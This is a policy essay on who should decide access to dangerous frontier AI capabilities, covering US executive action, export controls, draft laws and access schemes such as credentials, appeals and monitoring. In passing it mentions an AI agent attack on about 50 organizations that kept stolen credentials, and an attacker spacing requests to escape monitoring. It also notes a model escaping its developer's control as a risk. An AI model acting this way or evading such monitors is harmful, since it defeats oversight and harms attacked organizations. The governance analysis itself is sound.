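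Governments also have an authority that companies lack. The people who would die from an engineered pathogen are mostly not Anthropic's customers, and they never agreed to let Anthropic decide how much risk they should bear. Voters can remove a government that decides badly. This argument applies both to releasing a model and to lifting its safeguards. Anthropic decided on its own that no customer may get help with denial-of-service attacks and that a few may get help attacking power grids. Those may be good decisions, but they affect everyone who uses electricity. A government could publish a short list of tasks that developers may not unblock without permission. The list would change slowly, so a government's slowness would do less harm here than in reviewing individual applications.

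A single rule for all developers would also stop applicants from shopping around. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of approving a malicious applicant. If the applicant tries all five, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A shared check with the same accuracy would keep it at 5%. One mistaken approval would then open all five models, but an attacker usually needs only one. A common standard for release would also make developers less likely to lower their safety standards to compete.

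The American government's authority to decide is limited because only American voters can replace it, and many of the people who use these models, or who could be harmed by their misuse, live in other countries.

### How the US government became involved

Officials had influence over access to AI models before they had a procedure for using that influence. In April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos Preview, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. The officials cited security, and some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without hampering the government's own use.

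On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary process. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, and its director decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government work together to choose which partners get early access.

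The order counts the 30 days from the release to trusted partners, which comes before the public release, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days. Several news outlets instead described this as a review 30 days before public release. The designation depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered if it were mediocre at hacking.

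The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. But that disclaimer didn't limit the government's other powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Insurance Journal (2026) observed that the administration had done exactly what the order said the administration was not doing.

The White House next asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed to the limit because it saw this as a route to a public launch. It also said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

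In July, CNBC cited two anonymous sources who said the Trump administration was deciding which organizations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One expected future releases to need explicit government approval of each partner through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, saying that testing was voluntary and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

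Government records released since then favor the account of the process given by CNBC's sources. In a lawsuit described below, the government listed 28 messages it had sent to AI developers between June 25 and September 17. It said the messages named the trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model, and that it had taken the names from confidential customer lists. So it seems that the developers proposed customers and the government cleared them.

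The official denial could still be literally true if a developer is free to ignore the list, but ignoring it would be risky. Emil Michael, the vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate", according to Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* After what happened to Anthropic in June, a developer has good reason to take that seriously.

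Government control has nevertheless stayed narrower than CNBC's sources suggested. They left it unclear what would happen to Glasswing and Daybreak, but OpenAI still runs Daybreak, and Anthropic has accepted applications for its Mythos models from both organizations and individuals since October. The White House seems to clear who gets a model early, while the developers mostly decide who gets fewer blocks afterward. The main exception in cybersecurity is Anthropic's Specialized Access, where the US government helps review every application. Anthropic doesn't say which agency takes part or what happens if it and the agency disagree.

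### The lawsuit over the unpublished rules

The administration finished its voluntary framework around August 1. Officials then told a handful of technology companies that the administration would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". Companies not invited to the briefing had little idea what they would be agreeing to.

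Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains why. The group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers may use them, without legislation or outside oversight. It also points to the administration's record of rewarding and punishing companies.

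The government replied on October 30 that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the official index, which covers 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long. On the legal basis for the framework and Gold Eagle, the government pointed to a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld. It argued that disclosure could do grave damage to national security, and that some records contain confidential business information or privileged advice.

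Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published test would let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, and a list of companies with an unreleased hacking model would be useful to thieves. A column in Semafor, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, adds that the government may want to keep its plans for offensive use private, but that officials probably don't have much to hide yet because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

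None of this justifies hiding the procedure. The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish who decides, what an organization has to show, how long a decision takes and how to challenge a mistake. Anthropic does better here. Its guide lists the certificates a small testing firm needs, whereas companies that want to be on the government's list have had to guess at the requirements. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. The main advantage of a public authority is that the public can hold it to account, and it loses most of that advantage if nobody can read its rules.

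### Favoritism, delay and allies

The worry about political favor has a factual basis. In March, federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the administration's ban on government use of Anthropic's models and the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to The Decoder's *Federal judge blocks Trump's ban on Anthropic AI models*. The ruling was preliminary and concerned a dispute over military contracts, but the same administration was soon deciding which of Anthropic's customers could use its best model.

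People on both sides of American politics fear what the other side would do with this power. After the Democrats won Congress in November, Sacks predicted that they would require developers to get approval for new models and use that requirement to censor "disinformation". Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, quotes him at length in *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The Cato Institute makes a similar point about any administration, because no statute limits the government to the riskiest uses of AI. A law could reduce the danger by naming the harms that justify government action and requiring officials to prove their case to a judge.

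Governments also have their own interests. The NSA defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and an agency that is using a software flaw has a reason to want it left unrepaired. Such an agency is a poor choice to decide alone which defenders get a model that finds flaws. The officials who worried in April about their share of Anthropic's computing power also had a conflict of interest.

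Sacks's other objection is that federal testing before release would cause delays. In August, he called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for their licenses. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as predicting that models would sit in a queue while China caught up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that governments are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

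If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, a fixed 30-day review uses up about 15% of the time defenders have before attackers can download a similar model. That delay could be worthwhile if the review finds a serious jailbreak. An open-ended queue would be much worse. In June, officials took about a day to act on Amazon's report, which suggests they can move fast to stop a model. They then took 18 days to lift the controls. Officials have an incentive to delay approval because they will be blamed if a model they approve causes a disaster, while nobody can identify the networks that a delayed model would have protected.

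American control has also delayed allies' access. On May 31, Anthropic offered Mythos to the European Commission for use by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides were still negotiating terms on June 10, according to Pulcini's *Enisa e Anthropic negoziano ancora accesso a Mythos AI*. Two days later, US export controls cut off all foreign users, which complicated the talks further. ENISA had Mythos 5 in September, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. The agency therefore waited more than three months for access. The US government was only partly responsible for the delay, because the disagreement over terms started before the export controls.

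In September, the UK AI Security Institute also did not have Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's source. Two weeks later, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) covered a report that the White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared new models with partners. The institute's researchers later published tests of Mythos 5.1, so the exclusion was apparently temporary. Even so, it could have made Americans less safe, because the institute has been unusually good at finding jailbreaks that developers need to fix before release.

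### What the laws on offer would cover

An EU law already gives regulators power over releases. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The law, the AI Act, also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission could therefore object if a developer carelessly removed safeguards against dangerous uses or released a model with weak classifiers. But the Act doesn't require approval before release or set up a process for choosing trusted users, and keeping a model out of Europe doesn't help a European agency that wants to use it to find flaws.

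The United States has no comparable law. It has voluntary arrangements, including the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House and leading developers announced this year. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains that the developers promise to have internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The commitment does not specify when the government may intervene or with what powers.

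In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would let the government block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The draft defines a disaster as damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model, and that no other agency could suspend one. Outside evaluators would examine each developer and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

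If the bill had been in force in June and had also covered export controls used for this purpose, officials would have had to show a judge their evidence, and the known contents of the Amazon report would not have come close to the threshold. That would have protected Anthropic's customers, but the same threshold would also prevent the government from acting on smaller dangers. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that officials couldn't stop a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that helped criminals commit fraud.

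Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's leaked draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, especially in its emergency powers and in regulators' authority to write detailed rules. He added that someone who cares about safety might still want to limit those powers, because a president who disliked a company could easily abuse them. Mowshowitz, who quotes Bullock in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, is much harsher. He thinks Anthropic fears a government that enforces rules against it more than one that can't enforce rules against anybody.

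Both fears are reasonable, and a law could address both by allowing a short emergency suspension that ends automatically unless a judge extends it. Officials could then act the day after learning of a serious jailbreak, but they would have to produce evidence within days.

The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. CNA notes that Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has since promised to revise this part of the draft. His reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, describes the aim as blocking models with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, so the rule would apply to release.

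The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, relies on licensed private organizations. According to the commentary *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, these organizations would judge whether a developer's published safety framework, if followed, keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need such a framework. The bill also provides for emergency restrictions, with limited court review. In the Senate, negotiators from both parties have discussed letting the government block unsafe models and letting companies challenge the decision in court, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. Under the Senate idea, a model would stay blocked unless the company won its challenge, whereas Anthropic's draft would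 keep the model available until the government won in court.

In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Much of this applies before developers have anything to release. Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

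Sacks had already explained his reasoning in September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. This is a fair challenge to companies that call their products dangerous. But the best open-weight model is only about three months behind on general benchmarks, so if only two companies paused, developers with weaker safeguards would soon take the lead. The charge of regulatory capture also only partly fits the proposals. The framework behind Anthropic's bill would cover only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), so most startups would be exempt. Such a law is more likely to protect the largest companies through a shortage of qualified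 evaluators, because those companies could book the available ones first.

The table compares how far each measure reaches.

| Measure | Release | Which safeguards may be lifted | Who may have them lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 executive order | Voluntary tests of hacking ability | Not covered | Developer and government choose early-access partners together |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can restrict a model | Only through the duty to reduce systemic risk | Not covered |
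| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge can block a model at the Commerce Department's request | Only if lifting them creates the same extreme risk | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers, plus emergency restrictions | Only as far as the developer's safety framework covers it | Not covered |
| Amodei's November plan | Outside testing, plus power to block risky training | Not directly covered | Not covered |

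Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what form the party's AI legislation will take. Letting the government block a model's release under a published standard, with a judge to check the evidence, would improve on both the developers' own judgment and the improvised order of June. None of the proposed laws would do much about which customers get access. A security firm that Anthropic or OpenAI turned down would still have no one outside the company to appeal to, and a firm missing from the White House's list would still not know why.

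## What other ways of deciding access are there?

Biosecurity researchers, banks and security companies have developed other ways to decide who may use something dangerous, and some require less trust in the user. Suppose a university lab wants a Mythos-class model to predict which mutations would let a respiratory virus escape existing antibodies, so the lab can update a vaccine in time. Today Fable would probably send that request to a weaker model, and the lab would have to apply separately to each developer for access to a stronger one.

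### Managed access in biology

The most detailed proposal for biology is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks. The proposal is based on six case studies, 15 further interviews and a workshop. It is meant for specialized tools, such as models that design proteins, but a developer could apply the same steps to the biology abilities of a general model.

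The developer first gives the tool a risk level from 1 to 4, based on how much it could help someone misuse biology, for example by making a pathogen more harmful. The level may rise if the developer trained the tool on new laboratory data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact is at level 1, while a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments is at level 4.

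Next, the developer chooses between releasing the full model and offering it through an API. People who download the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't take it back. An API lets the developer keep control and watch for misuse, so the checks can be one step lighter.

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
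| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The developer then checks the user. An institutional email address is roughly enough to show that the user is identifiable and legitimate. To confirm that the user has a reason for access, the developer also makes a video call or checks an ID, and looks for signs that the user belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. To confirm a specific project, the developer checks grant documents or contacts a colleague of the user who knows about it. After granting access, the developer monitors use, for instance by looking for unusual numbers of queries.

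The virology lab would be asking for a level 4 ability through an API. Its lead scientist would have to pass an identity check, show some publications and explain the request, but would not have to document the project. Companies that make DNA to order often ask for more before they fill a high-risk order, including a signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. Lighter checks make some sense for a model, which supplies designs, not materials. But the reduced requirements for API access depend on monitoring, and Carter and Butchello concede that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped. A developer that has not tested its monitoring should ask for the project documents too.

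The main weakness is that the checks favor well-known institutions. People Carter and Butchello interviewed worried about how the checks would affect newer and poorer labs, especially in the Global South, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to judge unusual cases. Human review costs money that many academic developers don't have. Another interviewee said some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts.

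Existing databases show that scientists will accept some checks. GISAID, which holds influenza genomes, requires registration with an institutional email address. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data from volunteers, has a committee that oversees applications. Carter and Butchello cite both as precedents but give no figures on how many bad applicants the checks stop. However, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), customers can get past screening of DNA orders by splitting up an order or using AI to redesign the sequence.

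A general model also needs finer categories than a specialized tool, because the same model answers homework questions and questions about dangerous viruses. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse risky biology requests, recommends refusing one class of content to almost everyone and opening another to verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work. Even those scientists would face restrictions on the most dangerous pathogens, so the virology lab might get help with one virus but not another.

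### One credential for every developer

Under NTI's framework, the lab might still have to prove itself to every developer. Alternatively, a body that already knows the lab could check it once and issue a credential that all developers accept.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) describes how universities could vet researchers who want access. A research lab applies through its university, which confirms who the researchers are and vouches for the proposed use. The company hosting the model decides which institutions it trusts and refuses anyone on government sanctions lists. A university could also sponsor an independent researcher, but its standing would suffer if that person misused the model.

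The host then checks whether users' activity matches the purpose they declared. If a researcher developing influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins, the system flags the sequences and a reviewer lets the work continue. The same sequences would lead to a closer review if the user had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes. A person has to review the case before the host suspends anyone.

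The United States already divides the work this way for its most dangerous pathogens. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, federal law determines which pathogens need control and who may not handle them, the Justice Department assesses the security risk of individuals, and registered institutions decide who gets access day to day. A lab that has passed these checks for a virus has supplied much of the evidence an AI developer would want.

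A credential also has to work in other countries and for different levels of risk. Kurz (2026), in *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating*, proposes separating the record of what someone has proved from the decision about what that person may do. The virology lab could then use one credential everywhere, and it might be enough for questions about laboratory technique but not for questions about immune escape. Kurz would also trust an organization no more than the people responsible for it, so a front company with a valid registration would not qualify if nobody had vetted the people behind it.

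Kurz points to a registry run by SWIFT, the bank messaging network, through which banks already share documents about their customers. International rules against money laundering let a bank rely on another firm's customer checks, but the bank remains responsible if they were wrong. The same rule would limit how much work a shared AI credential saves, because Anthropic would remain responsible after accepting a university's word and so would have a reason to check the lab again. If the university took on the responsibility instead, it might refuse to sponsor valuable but risky research.

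Feldman and colleagues note that banks still process enormous numbers of transactions under these rules, which shows that identity checks need not halt ordinary business. They don't estimate how much crime the checks prevent, and they admit that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution.

A shared credential's main weakness is that one mistake affects every developer. A shared check gives an attacker fewer chances to find a lenient reviewer, but a stolen credential opens every model that accepts it. Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share lists of people who have lost access, so a scientist listed by mistake could lose access to every model at once. Developers would also need to check credentials often. If they checked only at a yearly renewal, a researcher who lost a university job would keep access for six months on average, compared with half a day if they checked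 daily.

No body yet issues such a credential worldwide. In a related proposal to US policymakers, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) recommends replacing a patchwork of incompatible requirements for biological data with a single access system and one data-use agreement. Developers, and then governments, would need to reach the same kind of agreement on a credential for AI models.

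### An independent reviewer

A shared system makes appeals more important, but Feldman and colleagues leave the appeals process to whoever runs it. An independent reviewer could hear appeals from applicants whom a developer has refused, publish its criteria and set deadlines. It should be separate from the security agencies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about access are quietly moving out of open politics and into national security.

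Suppose Anthropic refuses the virology lab access because it can't confirm the identity of one of the lab's foreign partners. The lab sends the reviewer its grant, its biosafety approval and an explanation of the partnership. The reviewer asks Anthropic for its reasons, calls the biosafety officer, and has to give a written decision within, say, ten working days.

Biosafety committees offer a partial precedent, since they review projects and not just people. But a committee usually belongs to the institution that wants the research to go ahead. UK Biobank's access committee is better placed to judge outside applicants, although it too works for the organization that holds the data. A body that reviews requests for access to AI models would need funding that does not depend on its decisions, such as a fixed levy on all developers. If developers could choose and pay their own reviewers, they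 would have a reason to choose lenient ones.

Appeals are harder to judge than first applications. In the earlier example, 1 in 1,000 requesters was malicious, and the better check passed 90% of legitimate requesters and 1% of malicious ones. Among those it refused, about 1 in 100 would be malicious, which is ten times the original share. A reviewer who gave everyone a second chance could let in many of the malicious requesters the check had refused. The reviewer needs new evidence, which is why the call to the biosafety officer matters.

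Appeals also correct only wrongful refusals, since nobody complains about being given access by mistake. A reviewer who hears only appeals will therefore tend to make the system more lenient, unless they also audit a random sample of approvals.

The main weakness of a voluntary reviewer is that it can only ask Anthropic to reconsider. A law could make the reviewer's decisions binding, but then a developer might have to serve a customer it distrusts, and if that customer did harm, a court would have to decide who was responsible. One compromise would let the developer refuse for a specific security reason, as long as the reviewer could see the evidence for it.

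### Products that return only a result

A developer needs to know less about users who cannot prompt the model. Anthropic took this approach in August, when it put Mythos 5 into Claude Security and began working with partners to build it into their security products. In Claude Security, a customer selects code, and the model returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person must approve each fix. The customer cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit.

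The main weakness is that the results can also be dual use, because a list of unrepaired flaws helps an attacker as well as a defender. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns, but ownership is hard to establish when anyone can copy an open-source project into their own account. This weakness matters less now that Fable can look for flaws too, but Mythos may find ones that Fable misses or refuses to look for.

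Biology has a small precedent. A US national laboratory that Carter and Butchello studied has a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the American population. When federal agencies ask about a scenario, the laboratory's staff run the model and brief them on the results, so the agencies never use it directly. The arrangement has had no serious operational difficulties, but limited computing power restricts how often the staff can run the full model, and they have few places to publish because most journals want open access to the underlying tools.

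A similar product could rank the virology lab's vaccine candidates without revealing which mutations would defeat them. Reviewers could also inspect results before they leave a secure computing environment, as *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes for work with sensitive pathogen data. The reviewers would hold back dangerous sequences and laboratory protocols. But the lab may need to know the mutations to design the next vaccine. Restricting outputs is harder for research than for software patches because the developer often doesn't know in advance what a useful research answer looks like.

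### Monitoring on data the customer holds

A developer can also be less strict at the start if it is likely to notice misuse later, which often requires records of many requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. But banks, law firms and hospitals often can't let a supplier store their data, and they objected when Anthropic began keeping Fable traffic for 30 days.

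Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened as a public beta on November 23, is meant to solve this problem. Metz describes how it works in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The customer keeps 30 days of prompts and answers in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. The cloud provider periodically runs Anthropic's software to scan the records for signs of a sophisticated attack. If the software finds any, both the customer and Anthropic get an alert, but Anthropic can't see the records.

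The alert the customer receives is called a Safety Case, but it is unrelated to the arguments for release that share the name. The alert contains no prompts or answers. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) adds that the customer's staff can't directly read the stored safety records, so an investigator may have to work out what happened from other sources. The system also doesn't automatically cover data that other features store, such as uploaded files and some agent sessions.

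OpenAI is building a similar system, Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company sees only the category and severity of an alert, and can use these to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer who disagrees can appeal by sharing the relevant records, though OpenAI still judges the appeal.

If the virology lab used such a system, its university would hold the records. An alert might go to a security team that understands stolen passwords but not viruses, so the university should also send biology alerts to its biosafety officer.

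The main weakness is that the customer investigates itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the customer must now staff the alert queue. A large bank can do that around the clock, but a small university may not look at an alert for days. If the institution is malicious, its staff will ignore the alert. Anthropic would still know that something had happened, but it would have to decide without seeing the evidence whether to suspend the customer. As of September, the company had not disclosed how long a period the software examines at once, which determines how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to escape notice.

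### A head start for defenders

Timed release gives selected defenders a dangerous model before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that this approach suits cybersecurity unusually well, because a model that finds flaws can help repair them almost as easily as it can help exploit them. It also warns that schools, hospitals and utilities may be too poor to use the head start. They may have to move to services run by a few large companies that got early access.

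How quickly people install fixes should also determine how long the head start lasts. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems get the fix each month, about 1.6% are still vulnerable after six months. But if 10% of all systems are too old to update and the rest are fixed at the same rate, about 11.4% are still vulnerable after six months and 10.2% after nine. The extra three months therefore protect only about 1.2% of systems, and replacing the old ones would do more good than extending the head start. A developer should end a head start when fixes have stopped spreading, rather than on a date chosen in advance.

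The virology lab could be among the defenders who get access first, along with vaccine manufacturers and the companies that screen DNA orders. But defenses in biology take longer to build than software patches, so the head start would have to be very long, or the developer would have to keep some blocks after it ended.

The main weakness is that someone has to choose who goes first, and everyone else is exposed if the model leaks or a rival catches up early. Just Security reports that European allies felt sidelined by Glasswing and questioned why a private American company was making decisions that affected their security.

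### Lifting the blocks for everyone

All of these arrangements restrict someone's access. A developer could instead lift the blocks for all users and rely on the law to punish those who do harm. The virology lab would get its answer at once, without paperwork, and so would a lab in a country with no recognized certificates. No company or agency could favor its friends when granting access. Blocks also lose their value once comparable open-weight models appear. Unlike publishing a model's weights, lifting a block is reversible.

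Victims would need to be able to sue the developer as well as the attacker, or the developer would have little reason to keep any block that customers disliked. Suppose courts can trace only one in five harmful cases to the model that contributed to them. A developer that paid for the full damage in those cases would pay an average of 20 cents for each dollar of harm. Courts could correct this by awarding five times the damage whenever they found the developer responsible. That could work for a $10 million break-in, but not for a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

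The main weakness of relying on the law is that it acts after the harm. If someone started an outbreak using the answer that had helped the virology lab, a successful lawsuit years later would not undo the deaths. The threat of prosecution, like the threat of a ban, also does little to deter someone with nothing to lose.

The case for lifting blocks is therefore good where the harm is limited, traceable and repairable, or where attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. That covers a lot of ordinary security work and basic biology, but not work on immune escape in dangerous viruses.

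Liability can also encourage developers to vet users. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests that governments consider a safe harbor, meaning protection from legal claims, for developers that run an approved system for authorizing dual-use work. A developer that opened the same capabilities to everyone would not get that protection. Developers might do only what the safe harbor required, so a government would have to update the conditions as models improved.

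### Comparing and combining them

| Arrangement | Speed | Conflict of interest | Right of appeal | Reach | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Quick for low risk, slower for high risk | The host judges its own users | Depends on the host | One tool or platform at a time | The public, or little-known labs that the host refuses |
| Shared credential | Slow once, then quick everywhere | Institutions vouch for their own staff | Needs a separate body | All developers that accept it, in countries that recognize it | The public or the excluded person, at every developer at once |
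| Independent reviewer | Adds days or weeks | Low if its funding is independent | Yes | As far as developers agree or the law requires | The public, since the reviewer loses little |
| Output-limited product | Immediate | The developer sells the product | Seldom needed | All customers of one developer's product | Owners of the flawed software, or users who need more |
| Customer-held monitoring | Quick access, with alerts afterward | The customer investigates itself | To the developer, at OpenAI | One developer's eligible customers | People harmed before anyone acts on an alert |
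| Timed release | Quick for a few, months for others | The developer chooses who goes first | None built in | Mostly large American organizations so far | Whoever was left out |
| Open access with liability | Immediate | The developer profits but can't pay for a catastrophe | Not needed for access, and courts decide on damages | Everywhere the model is on sale, under different laws | Victims first, then the developer if they can prove their case |

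Most of these arrangements can work together because they act at different times. For the virology lab, the university's biosafety committee could approve the project, and an outside body could issue a credential based on that approval. The developer would then lift only the blocks that prevented the approved work, and monitoring would use records that the university holds. If the developer rejected the credential, the lab could appeal to an independent reviewer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends similar layers for scientific AI, along with limits on models buying materials by themselves and a requirement that a person authorize risky experiments.

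DNA companies could add a further check if they knew where a design came from. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) explains that these companies can't easily tell whether someone designed a sequence for a safe purpose, and proposes logs of the design process that others can verify. The virology lab could send such a log with its order, and the company could compare the log with the approved project.

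A shared credential could also determine who gets a head start, and output-limited products could serve the schools and hospitals that don't qualify for one. A developer can't restrict a capability to vetted people and open it to everyone at the same time, but it can open the capability after the head start and keep vetting people for newer ones. Liability can apply alongside all of these arrangements.

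Layers of protection such as vetting and monitoring help less if the same attacker can defeat more than one of them. Suppose vetting lets through 1% of malicious applicants, and monitoring misses 20% of those. If the two fail independently, 0.2% of malicious applicants get access and are not stopped. Now suppose that half of the applicants who pass vetting control the institution that vouched for them and receives the alerts. They can ignore every alert, so the share triples to 0.6%. The institution that vouches for a lab should therefore not be the only one that can act on alerts about that lab.
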